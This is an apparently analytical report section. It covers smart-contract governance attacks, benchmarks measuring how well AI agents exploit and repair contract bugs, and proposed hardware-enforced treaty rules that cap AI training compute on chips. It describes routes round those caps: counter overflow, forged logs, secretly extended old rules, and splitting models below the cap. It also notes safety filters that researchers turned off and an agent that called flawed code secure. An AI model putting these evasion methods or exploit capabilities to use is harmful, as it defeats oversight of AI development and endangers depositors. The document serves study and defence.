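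Beanstalk's one-day delay came before the attacker borrowed the votes needed to pass the proposal, when depositors had little reason to expect it to succeed. A timelock between the vote and the proposal's execution would have given them a chance to leave, but Beanstalk had none. As a further protection, Compound's voting contract counts the tokens each person held at an earlier block, so tokens borrowed for a single transaction carry no votes.

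In May 2023, an attacker took over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether came from, without needing a large loan. The pools that hold its deposits have fixed code, but holders of its token, TORN, control other parts of the project through a separate governance contract. The attacker submitted a proposal and told voters that it used the same logic as an earlier one they had accepted. It also had an extra function that let the attacker destroy the proposal's contract.

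After voters approved the proposed contract, the attacker destroyed it and put different code at the same address. The governance contract had recorded only the address, so it ran the new code, which gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 held by genuine voters. The governance contract could have prevented the swap by recording a fingerprint of the code and checking it again before execution. Ethereum has since restricted the self-destruct command, so this trick no longer works.

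The attacker could now take the TORN that voters had locked in the governance contract, and sold some of it. The attacker could not take the ether in the pools, because the governance contract had no power over the pools. Within days the attacker proposed to return control to the voters, who had no way to force this, and the proposal passed.

These methods were unusual, but thieves have often used upgrades. Wang and colleagues collected 37 security incidents related to upgrades. In 14 of them, somebody installed malicious code, at a cost of $115 million. Only six involved variables in the wrong slots, the problem researchers had studied most. A mistaken upgrade can also be hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues found 97 upgrades to addresses that could not run code and 47 to the zero address. In one standard design, the upgrade function is part of the implementation, so an upgrade to an empty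 address also removes the means of undoing it and leaves the contract in much the same state as the frozen Parity wallets.

### When the platform changes

A contract can become unsafe while its own code stays the same, because the blockchain that runs it can change. Ethereum had planned an upgrade called Constantinople for 16 January 2019. One of its changes would have cut the gas charge for changing a storage slot again within the same transaction from 5,000 units to 200.

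Solidity's standard payment command gives the recipient only 2,300 units of gas. Under the old gas charges, that was too little to change anything in storage, and many programmers relied on this to prevent reentrancy. The new charges would have made 2,300 units enough.

The security company ChainSecurity published an example the day before the planned upgrade. A contract holds deposits for pairs of people and splits each deposit according to a percentage that the pair can set. The attacker controls both accounts in one pair and sets the first account's share to 100%. The contract pays the whole deposit to the first account, whose code uses the 2,300 units of gas to change the share to 0%. The contract then uses the new percentage to calculate the second account's payment, and pays it the same amount again from other people's deposits. Under the old gas rules, the attempt to change the percentage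 during the payment would have run out of gas.

The Ethereum Foundation announced a delay about 32 hours before the Constantinople upgrade was due. Everyone who ran a node had to install new software before the planned block. Researchers who searched the blockchain had not found a live contract with the weakness, but there was no time to rule one out. Constantinople went ahead at the end of February without the lower fee for changing storage. When Ethereum's developers introduced a revised version in December, they added a rule that a program with 2,300 units of gas or less left cannot change storage at all.

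The programmers had reasonably assumed that the old prices would stay, but they had no guarantee of this. A proof that such a contract was safe would have needed the same assumption. So the trusted computing base of a contract that cannot be changed includes the future decisions of the people who maintain the blockchain. In this case, they decided to protect the old contracts and postponed the Constantinople upgrade as an emergency measure. Constantinople also introduced the command that the Tornado Cash attacker used four years later to put new code at an old address.

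### The BN254 warning

Contract code that cannot be changed can also stay in use after its cryptography is no longer secure. Tornado Cash gives each depositor a secret note. To withdraw, the holder sends the pool a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the note matches a deposit and has not been used before, without revealing which deposit it matches. Anyone who could forge such a proof could withdraw other people's ether.

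The proofs rely on BN254, an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. A computer can quickly add a point to itself a secret number of times, but finding that number from the result should take impossibly long.

On 6 December 2026 Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, published a post titled *A security warning about the BN254 curve*. According to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), they wrote that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against attackers without a quantum computer. White noted that the post did not explain the weakness or estimate the cost of an attack. Separately, Drake warned of a real possibility that an attacker could empty Tornado Cash's pools by forging a single proof, and for much less money than they contained. He advised people to assume that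 well-resourced attackers could already do it.

Outsiders cannot yet check this. Nobody has reported an attack, and published estimates of BN254's strength do not suggest that one is practical. *BN254 security level*, by the audit company Zellic, puts it at around 102 bits, down from 128 before mathematicians improved a method for attacking such curves. An attack would then need roughly 2^102, or 5 × 10^30, steps, which would take about 160,000 years on a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second. Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, had already moved to a stronger curve because of the lower estimate. If Drake is right about the cost, somebody must know a much better method than the ones behind that estimate.

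The researchers have a good reason to keep the details secret. People who find a flaw usually publish it after the developers have installed a fix, and the theft from Wormhole showed the danger of publishing first. Tornado Cash's developers cannot install a fix, because in 2020 they gave up the power to replace the part of each pool that checks proofs, so that users would not have to trust them. Publishing the details will therefore be dangerous for as long as there is money in the pools.

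The Foundation told users to withdraw over the coming weeks without rushing. The four pools held about 306,483 ether, worth around $444 million, according to figures from The Block that CoinLab quotes. White puts the value at $491 million. About 5,150 ether left the pools in the first three hours. At that pace the pools would be empty in about a week, but owners who have lost their notes or missed the news will not withdraw. The researchers told users never to share their notes and to watch for fake recovery services.

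Ethereum could in principle replace the pools' checking code through a hard fork, but depositors would be unwise to count on that after the rejection of EIP-999. Recovering money after a theft would be harder than it was for The DAO, because a withdrawal with a forged proof would look like an honest one. The ledger would show who had deposited ether, but not which depositors had already withdrawn it.

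### Repair powers compared

The main ways of intervening differ in speed and in what they can repair. A timelock repairs nothing, but it gives people time to examine a change or withdraw their money.

| Power | Speed in practice | Who must be trusted | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause switch | 46 minutes at KelpDAO; often hours or days | Whoever holds the switch | Stops further losses, but returns nothing |
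| Vote followed by a timelock | At least seven days at Compound | Voters, and the people who check changes during the delay | Any code the voters control |
| Security council | Three days at Arbitrum | Nine of 12 members | Code and, at Arbitrum, anyone's balance |
| Freeze by validators | Hours on Sui, after Cetus | The validators | Keeps stolen assets in place |
| Change to the chain's rules | A week on Sui; 33 days for The DAO | Most validators or miners, and the users who follow them | Balances and code, even in fixed contracts |

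The power to pause a contract is the least dangerous one to give to a few people, because they cannot use it to take money. They can still use it to lock everyone out, so Balancer's developers let their power to pause expire, and the attacker chose the pools where it had expired. A pause also has to cover the faulty function. Compound's pause did not cover rewards, and Nomad had no pause.

Hossain and colleagues propose combining a pause with a vote. Once enough stakeholders have voted for an upgrade, the old version stops running and stays off while they finish deciding and install the new one. At Compound, this could have stopped the overpayments days before the repair was ready. Hossain and colleagues do not report how the design performs under attack.

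A timelock is useful only if somebody reads the new code and users can leave before it takes effect. It doesn't protect users from a council that can bypass it. But the council needs that ability, because attackers can learn where a flaw is from a public repair that waits a week to take effect. BlockSec's concern that Arbitrum's council is limited only by its own governance rules applies to any group with this power.

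Changing the chain's rules is the only way to repair a contract that has no upgrade mechanism. Such a change needs more agreement than any other remedy, and it can affect only assets still on that chain. Hydration paused its network after the theft in December 2026, but the attacker moved 361 ether and 1.35 million dollar-pegged tokens to Ethereum, which Hydration's operators could not pause. The operators offered the attacker 10% of the money for returning it.

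### Fixed or changeable code

Wang and colleagues collected 37 incidents that involved more than $400 million, most of which would not have happened if the contracts had lacked an upgrade mechanism. The list is weak evidence about whether upgradeability is worth having, because it omits the main benefit, which is that developers can fix bugs before anyone exploits them. The harm from contracts that cannot be changed is just as hard to measure, because the surveys classify a theft by its bug and not by whether somebody could have repaired the contract in time.

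In many thefts, being able to change the contract's code would have made no difference. At Truebit and Beanstalk, the theft itself took a single transaction, too fast for any upgrade to stop it. An upgrade helps when someone finds the flaw before an attacker does and acts on it. Parity's developers had about three months between 3esmit's message and the freeze, but did not act in time.

Ethereum's deposit contract is the best example of successful fixed code. It does very little, and people have proved its main properties. The network can also change how it uses the contract's records, as it did in May 2025, so the system around the fixed contract can adapt. Tornado Cash's pools both hold the money and check the proofs, so no surrounding system can adapt for them. Some other applications that rely on BN254 can switch to a different proof system by a vote, so their users may not have to leave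 if the weakness is real.

Tornado Cash's developers would have put deposits at risk if they had kept their power over the pools and passed it to the TORN holders. The attacker who took over the governance contract in 2023 could then have installed a proof checker that accepted anything and emptied the pools. A delay of several weeks on that power would have let depositors withdraw first. The same delay might be short enough now, since the Foundation thinks users have weeks to leave, but it would be far too long for a flaw like Compound's, which anyone could exploit as soon as it became public.

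## Controlled experiments: AI agents that find, exploit and repair contract bugs

AI agents can now exploit many flawed contracts without human help, often for a few dollars of computing per attempt. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and try again. Agents are much worse at repairing the same flaws without breaking something else. Researchers have tested them on hundreds of past thefts, but the results vary widely with how much help the agent gets.

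### Testing on copies of a blockchain

A blockchain's history is public, so researchers can recreate Ethereum as it stood just before a theft. The copy runs on a single computer, with the same contracts and balances as the real chain. An agent tries to take money from a contract in the copy, and a grading program checks whether the agent's balance has risen. Researchers can then use market prices from that time to value the simulated theft in dollars.

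Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method in SCONE-bench, which Anthropic published in December 2025. It tests agents on 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the agent received the source code, a million units of the chain's currency to trade with, and one hour. It had to find the flaw itself and finish with at least 0.1 units more than it started with.

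Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. An attacker searching for flaws should expect to earn far less, because every contract in the test was already known to be exploitable. The training data might also have included accounts of the thefts, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at thefts that took place after that data ended. The three strongest models exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, for up to $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, reproducing 13 of the 20 thefts that took place after its own training data ended.

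Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, so the total is a poor guide to a typical contract. The dollar figures still show differences in skill that a success rate does not. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also looked for other pools with the same weakness. The amount stolen depended most on how much money the contract held and had almost no correlation with the complexity of the code.

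### Searching contracts with no known flaw

A harder test is to search contracts that nobody is known to have exploited. Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain over six months in 2025. They kept the 2,849 that were actively traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each searched all the contracts once and found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. In one contract, a function that was supposed to estimate a user's rewards paid them out. The other contract let anyone collect fees if a token's creator had not named a recipient. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would have made $218. Without the more valuable flaw, the search would have lost money.

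The researchers could not reach the developers of either contract. While they were arranging to rescue the money in the first, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second contract's flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

### EVMbench and its re-evaluation

OpenAI, the investment company Paradigm and OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. It uses serious bugs that auditors reported in 40 code reviews, most of which were public contests. Agents have to find the bugs in a whole codebase, repair them without breaking normal functions, or exploit them on a small local blockchain.

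Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.6% of the 120 bugs in EVMbench. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72.2% of a curated subset and repaired 41.5% of the bugs in the repair task, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists 117 bugs and an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5, which is about six months older, scored 33.3% on the same task. EVMbench's creators concluded that the main difficulty was finding a bug, not exploiting or repairing it.

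Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) disputed this in March in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested was released. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. Five agents then tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours for each, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. Zhou works for BlockSec, which sells security services and has an interest in showing that customers still need human auditors.

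One possible explanation for the gap is that the models' training data included EVMbench's bugs. About 36 of the 40 reviews were published before August 2025, early enough to be in the training data of many of the models. OpenZeppelin (2026) made the same criticism and also found at least four "high severity" bugs in the test that can't be exploited. In one case, the supposed attack relied on an arithmetic error that the contract's version of Solidity prevents. OpenZeppelin sells audits too, but anyone can check its claim about the invalid bugs against the code.

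Prior knowledge probably isn't the main reason. Agents did not find it harder to detect flaws in the new thefts. When Peng and colleagues repeated the EVMbench detection test, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.5% of the bugs, compared with 65% of the flaws in the new cases. The comparison is imperfect because each new case had only one flaw. But Opus 4.5 had also exploited most of the SCONE-bench contracts whose thefts were too recent to be in its training data.

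The tasks differed more. EVMbench's agents attacked contracts that the researchers had set up on an otherwise clean chain. In the re-evaluation, agents worked on a copy of a busy real chain and had to figure out how the target depended on other contracts, obtain the tokens they needed and end with a net profit. Many spent most of their time reading code, or gave up after several failed transactions. SCONE-bench also used copies of real chains, but its agents began with a million units of currency, had a tool for finding trading routes and got eight attempts.

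The agents may also have been more capable than the zero suggests. If the 22 thefts are a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 13%. Nearly all the agents detected six fairly simple flaws but none could exploit them, which suggests that the test's set-up was part of the problem. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that time limits may have caused some failures, and that they reached the models through an intermediary whose versions might differ from the official ones.

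A failed search can also give false reassurance. None of the 26 agent set-ups found either of two bugs in a wallet contract's signature checks, and Opus 4.6 described the faulty part as secure.

### CyberChainBench

*CYBERCHAINBENCH* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well AI agents detect, exploit and repair contract bugs on copies of real chains, using 541 past incidents on nine blockchains. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on repair.

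These scores measure different things, and the agents got more help with each successive task. For detection, an agent received only the contract's address and the date, and had to name both the faulty function and the type of flaw. For exploitation, it was told the function and the type of flaw, and its score was the average share of the original attacker's profit that it took, up to 100%. For repair, it could also study the original attack.

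GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulated money across 200 exploit cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per case. The researchers had turned off the models' safety filters where they could, so an ordinary customer might get more refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited nothing in the re-evaluation but scored 37.4% here, where it had hints and a tool that tested each attempt.

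A repair counted only if it stopped the original attack and all the sampled legitimate transactions still worked. GPT-5.5's repairs stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but more than half of those repairs broke at least one legitimate transaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but passed the full test in only 1.1%, because its typical repair blocked normal callers as well as attackers.

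The test replayed only the attack that had happened, so a repair that passed might still leave the contract open to a different one, as Slock.it's fix for The DAO did. But agents had only 30 minutes, and developers would normally have longer.

Repair results were better in EVMbench, where GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the benchmark's bugs when told which mechanism was broken. CyberChainBench's agents also had the flaw's location but did far worse. The test cases may explain the difference, since a repair to a live contract has to work with the contract's existing records and everything its users already do.

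Huang and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of prior knowledge by comparing older incidents with those from 2025 onwards. Detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower for the newer incidents, while exploit and repair scores were only 2 to 6 points lower. This makes sense if published reports help a model identify flaws more than they help it write working code. The comparison probably understates the effect, though, because some of the newer incidents may have been in the training data. Huang and colleagues treat everything from 2025 as too recent for all the models, but OpenZeppelin gives training cutoffs of May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2.

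### Results with a newer model

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exploited every contract in an updated version of SCONE-bench. They tested the models on 12 thefts from after 1 January 2026, later than any of the models' training cutoffs, and again allowed eight attempts. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model.

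Twelve cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One of them was Truebit, from which the real attacker took about $26.6 million, so that contract alone may account for much of the total. Still, the result makes the zero from March a poor guide to what agents can do now, at least when they have money to trade with and several attempts.

| Test | Cases | Help for the agent | Best exploit result |
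|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 20 thefts after Opus 4.5's training cutoff | A million units of currency; eight attempts | 13 of 20 |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | Curated audit bugs | Contracts set up on a clean chain | 72.2% |
| Re-evaluation, March 2026 | 22 thefts after the models' release | No hints; agent had to obtain its own tokens | 0 of 22 |
| SCONE-bench update, May 2026 | 12 thefts from 2026 | Eight attempts | 12 of 12 |
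| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 past thefts | Type and location of the flaw | 43.7% of the original profit, on average |

Truebit also shows how quickly a clean scan can become outdated. Of the Claude models tested, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit its contract, so an owner who had scanned it with an earlier model would probably have found nothing. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

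### AI in real thefts

Outside controlled experiments, it is hard to tell whether an attacker used AI, because a transaction looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. CertiK counted 344 security incidents in the first half of 2026, with losses of more than $1.3 billion. CertiK investigator Natalie Newson said in an article carried by LCX that proving AI had found an exploit "can be difficult", and that she looks for changes in attackers' behaviour instead.

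Some of that behaviour suggests automation. Stephen Ajayi of the security company Hacken told DL News that attackers were probing thousands of contracts within minutes and trying identical exploits on many at once, though an ordinary script could also do this. DL News described the Truebit theft as a likely but unconfirmed case of AI use. Two Claude models later exploited the same contract, which shows that an agent could have carried out the theft but doesn't confirm that one did.

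Reports of two other incidents are more definite but offer little evidence. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) attributes a $4.7 million bridge theft to attackers who used AI on ageing code. OECD's *Boltz Suspends Bitcoin Swap Services After AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes a service that shut down because attackers found flaws faster than its developers could fix them, although users' money was safe. Both are short, machine-written summaries, and neither explains how anyone knew the attackers had used AI.

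AI may so far have helped thieves more by deceiving people, which better contract code would not prevent, than by finding contract bugs. The theft of more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in 2026 broke the record set at Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and manipulate staff (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

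### Who gains from cheaper searches

An attacker who scans contracts at random makes a profit only if the average flaw is worth more than the cost of finding it:

break-even value = cost of one scan / share of scans that find a usable flaw.

In the search of 2,849 contracts, each scan cost $1.22 and two succeeded, so an attacker would break even if each success yielded about $1,738. If scans cost a tenth as much, $174 would be enough, and many small contracts that are now hardly worth attacking would become targets. Costs have been falling quickly. Xiao and colleagues found that the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models.

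Gervais and Zhou (2025) calculated in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* that when one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, attackers break even at $6,000 per exploit, while defenders need $60,000. One would expect this tenfold gap if defenders received a reward of 10% of the money at risk and attackers kept all of it.

That comparison applies to outsiders who search for bugs for a living. A contract's owner has much more to gain from a search, because it could protect all the money in the contract. With $1 million at stake, a $1,000 search is worth buying if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing a total loss. The owner can also search before launch, when a repair is easy and there is nothing to steal. Cheaper searches should therefore help careful developers of new contracts.

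Once a contract is live, attackers need only one flaw, and they can test an exploit on a copy of the chain to see whether it makes money. Defenders have to find every usable flaw and sort the real ones from false alarms. Neither EVMbench nor its re-evaluation penalizes false alarms, so an agent could score well on both and still waste an auditor's time, as the older automated tools do.

Defenders are at the greatest disadvantage with old contracts. Attackers can scan them again whenever a better model appears, but often nobody maintains them or can change the code. Only 153 of CyberChainBench's 541 contracts had an upgrade mechanism. In the other 72%, even a perfect repair written before the theft could not have been applied to the contract. Finding the flaw early could still have helped if users had withdrawn their money or friendly hackers had rescued it.

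### When repairs take longer than attacks

Suppose an attacker and a developer run the same model on the same contract and both find a flaw within an hour. The attacker can exploit it at once, but the developer has to write a repair, check it and get it approved, which took at least seven days at Compound. To prevent the exploit, the developer has to find the flaw more than a week before the attacker does. A faster model shortens both searches but not this delay.

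Low repair scores make that delay harder to remove. If fewer than one in four automatic repairs works, someone has to review each one before it is installed. Better repair scores would allow shorter reviews, though voters would still have to rule out a takeover like the one at Beanstalk. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview only on exploitation, so their results do not show whether repair has improved as quickly.

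Publishing the repair for review also gives attackers information, as may have happened at Wormhole. In EVMbench, a hint about the broken mechanism raised GPT-5.2's exploit score from 62.5% to 76.4%. A proposed repair reveals more than that hint did, because it shows which lines are wrong. With capable agents, many more people could turn that information into an exploit during a public waiting period. An alternative is to keep the repair secret, as with the BN254 warning, but then the people asked to approve it have to trust whoever wrote it.

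Agents, like people, can be trusted to pause a contract sooner than to rewrite its code. Gemini's repairs were useless as permanent fixes, but a function that rejects every call does stop the theft while people work on a proper fix. Each false alarm would still cause harm, though, and an attacker might learn to trigger one.

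## What carries over to treaty rules on AI chips

Rules on AI chips could fail in several of the ways that smart contracts have failed, including numbers that overflow and updates that lock everybody out. The designers of flexHEG would have two advantages over contract programmers: strangers could not add code to the system, and every chip would have to install repairs. But they would face harder opponents, because a chip's owner can attack the hardware, can break a rule without anyone noticing, and may be a state with a veto over repairs.

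### How the rules would change

The guarantee processor, the part of a flexHEG device that applies the rules, stores a list of authorised signers and the number of signatures, k, that an update needs. In sample code from Petrie and Aarne, it handles a proposed update as follows:

1. It calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware.
2. It goes through the signatures and skips any from a party that is not on the list or that it has already counted.
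3. It checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint and the signer's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

The approval threshold for an update can depend on what the update changes. Replacing the whole program might require a large majority of signers, while adjusting a setting within an agreed range might require a smaller one. An update can also change the list of signers, the threshold or the approval code itself, so two states could start the system and admit others later without making new chips.

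If an update needs five of seven signatures, any three signers can block it. In their companion report on treaties, Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand its own veto, because the others could otherwise write rules against it, for example by slowing a type of chip that only one country uses. Their basic design therefore requires a signature from every member of a small group of major states or blocs. This protects each member, but it also lets the member most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be.

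An owner who dislikes a newly approved rule can simply not install it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose an expiring licence that states the oldest acceptable version of the rules. The guarantee processor stops the chip if the licence has run out or the installed version is too old. The licence can arrive on any medium, so this works for chips without an internet connection. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten that delay but make more work for operators. The ten-minute updates that Dalrymple suggested would need a constant incoming signal, which he thinks a one-way link could carry without letting any data out.

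Aarne and Petrie put the expiry date in the rules themselves. The first versions might last only a month, so the approvers could fix bugs quickly. If the approvers could not agree on a successor, every chip would stop working. A state that had found a way round the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign a new version so that its rivals' chips would shut down. To prevent a shutdown, a majority of approvers, or perhaps just one, could extend the current version.

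Extensions create a loophole, however. After all the approvers adopt a stricter version, a few of them could secretly extend the old one for use in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, or keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details of that device to further research.

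The designers also consider a baseline ruleset, which would apply when a chip's current rules expired and guarantee a minimum set of uses. It might permit any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside, or specific approved work, such as running a model that the authorities consider safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, because the approvers could never take these uses away.

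If nobody can revoke the minimum ruleset, nobody can reliably repair it either. Petrie and Aarne warn that a security flaw in it would be impossible to patch without the users' cooperation. Tornado Cash's developers accepted the same trade-off when they gave up control of its pools. Its depositors had a reason to withdraw when they heard of the BN254 weakness, but a chip owner who benefits from a loophole has a reason to keep the flawed rules. Suppose the minimum allows groups of 1,000 chips, and a flaw in the bandwidth check lets an owner join a hundred such groups together. The owner could let the current rules expire and train on 100,000 chips indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie think a minimum ruleset would be very difficult to build into early versions, though later ones might add it.

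### What exists in late 2026

Governance built fully into the chip is not yet available for most hardware, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that monitors a chip's power consumption. They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction.

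Existing security features would also give little protection against an owner with physical access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate CPU to isolate memory and verify code, and that manufacturers do not design against physical attacks. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites researchers to apply for money to close such gaps with designs that could be in use within one to five years. It gives priority to firmware updates and devices that fit existing chips.

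The US Congress is considering a much simpler requirement, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to prevent smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, that version would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count, so a chip might need no new code.

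The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The main export bill would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Export rules and location checks from one government are very different from training rules that rival states approve together.

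### An illustration: counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne have published a scheme for counting the operations behind a model when thousands of chips share the work. The faults discussed here are mistakes that an implementation might contain, and nobody has reported them in a real system. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations. The scheme works like this:

1. Each chip switches off and on to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets the chip's own count to zero.
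2. The processor keeps a log with a separate count for every session whose work could have influenced the chip's data.
3. Before sending data to another chip, it sends the whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions it already lists, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The sum of the log is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data. Keeping a separate count for each source prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only totals, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The logs give the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes.

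An ordinary 64-bit counter would overflow. It can hold only about 1.8 × 10^19, so it would wrap round to zero about 5.4 million times on the way to the cap of 10^26 operations. A single Nvidia H100 chip, at the 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second that Petrie and Aarne use in another estimate, would wrap its counter every 2.6 hours. The other chips always keep the higher count, so they would ignore the lower numbers it reported after wrapping. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then never appear to have done more than about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the cap, unless its chips restarted and got new session numbers.

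Petrie and Aarne avoid this by setting aside 96 bits for each count, enough for values up to about 7.9 × 10^28. But the sum of the logged counts could still wrap round, as BeautyChain's did, if a faulty or rigged device reported counts close to the maximum. The processor should therefore reject any single count above the cap and stop as soon as the running total passes it, so that no intermediate sum can exceed twice the cap. Satoshi fixed Bitcoin the same way in 2010.

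A chip can keep computing while it sends data, so the operation count it reports may be too low. Suppose its count is 1,000 when it sends its log, and it performs 500 more operations during the transmission. The last part of the data may depend on 1,500 operations, but the receiver has recorded only 1,000. The DAO lost its money through a similar ordering mistake, because it paid out before updating its records.

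Petrie and Aarne propose adding a buffer to the reported count. For example, the chip might report 1,100, and its guarantee processor would halt the transmission if the true count passed that number. The processor could also hold back incoming data until the transmission finished, so that it couldn't affect the outgoing data. The buffer makes the reported count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because receivers keep the highest figure for each session instead of adding reports together.

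**False counts.** A receiver must verify that a log is genuine, just as a bridge must verify a message. In the proposed design, the guarantee processors look up each other's public keys, exchange secret session keys and use these to encrypt and authenticate their messages. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's chips, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. To save work, each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one recipient could forge messages from the sender to the others. To counter this, the sender could occasionally sign a fingerprint of its past messages with its private key, which no recipient has.

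A tampered counter would still produce false logs with valid signatures, much as KelpDAO's verifier signed a false message. The guarantee processor can check for this by comparing the count with the chip's power consumption or by recalculating a random sample of the results.

Data from outside the network has no log. If the receiver counted it as zero operations, an owner could save the results of one large run and present them as fresh data for the next. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor record a fingerprint of all outside data. The owner could then use the data only after an auditor confirmed where it came from or a waiting period passed. With a three-month wait between runs of 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 would take more than two years.

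If the approvers passed an update that left the list of signers empty by mistake, the sample approval code would skip every signature on the next update, never reach the threshold k and reject the update. Every later update would fail in the same way, including one to restore the list. If the same signers also issued the licences, every chip would stop when its last licence ran out. This would be the Parity freeze on a much larger scale. A threshold higher than the number of signers would have the same effect. The sample code also counts names rather than keys, so someone whose key was listed under two names would have two votes.

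Petrie and Aarne present the code as a sketch, and a finished version could test a new list of signers before adopting it. The device should reject a list that is empty, repeats a key or has fewer signers than the threshold. It should also keep the old signers until enough of the new ones have signed a test message, because a list can pass those checks and still contain keys that nobody holds.

Even a correct count could fail to serve the treaty's purpose. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could train several smaller models, each below the cap, and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Each chip's records would show only a separate model. The researchers expect the split to reduce performance, and suggest setting caps low enough to account for this workaround.

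### Where chips are easier to protect

On a flexHEG chip, unlike on Ethereum, only the approvers can install rule code, so an attacker could not connect a program to it as the DAO attacker did. But owners choose the work their chips perform, which gives them a lot of control over the rule code's inputs, and BeautyChain's attacker needed only control over inputs.

Rule code on a chip may also have an easier task. No program can predict what every other program will do, but a guarantee processor can record operations as they happen and stop the chip when it reaches the limit. Petrie and Aarne note that the theoretical limits on analysing programs do not affect such a record. It also helps that AI chips mostly repeat a small number of mathematical operations.

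Forced updates are the largest advantage chips would have over smart contracts. Most of the exploited contracts in CyberChainBench had no upgrade mechanism, whereas expiring licences would make owners install a repair to keep using their chips. But a faulty update would reach the same chips just as quickly, within a few months. Smart contracts, however, differ from one another, and most of them kept working after each theft.

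### Where chips are harder to protect

A thief has to attack a contract through the functions it offers, whereas a chip's owner has physical access to the device. One known attack disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks the signature on its firmware, so that the check passes when it should fail. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a state that wanted to break a compute cap might have to open thousands of chips one by one, while a software flaw could let it bypass the cap on all of them at once.

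States also have more patience and more staff than most thieves. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on a secret violation, and thousands if a state openly abandoned the treaty. A state might also have helped design the chips and planted a weakness that only it knew about. Well-funded people would search treaty chips for flaws from the first day, whereas the surveys of contracts include many flaws that nobody bothered to look for.

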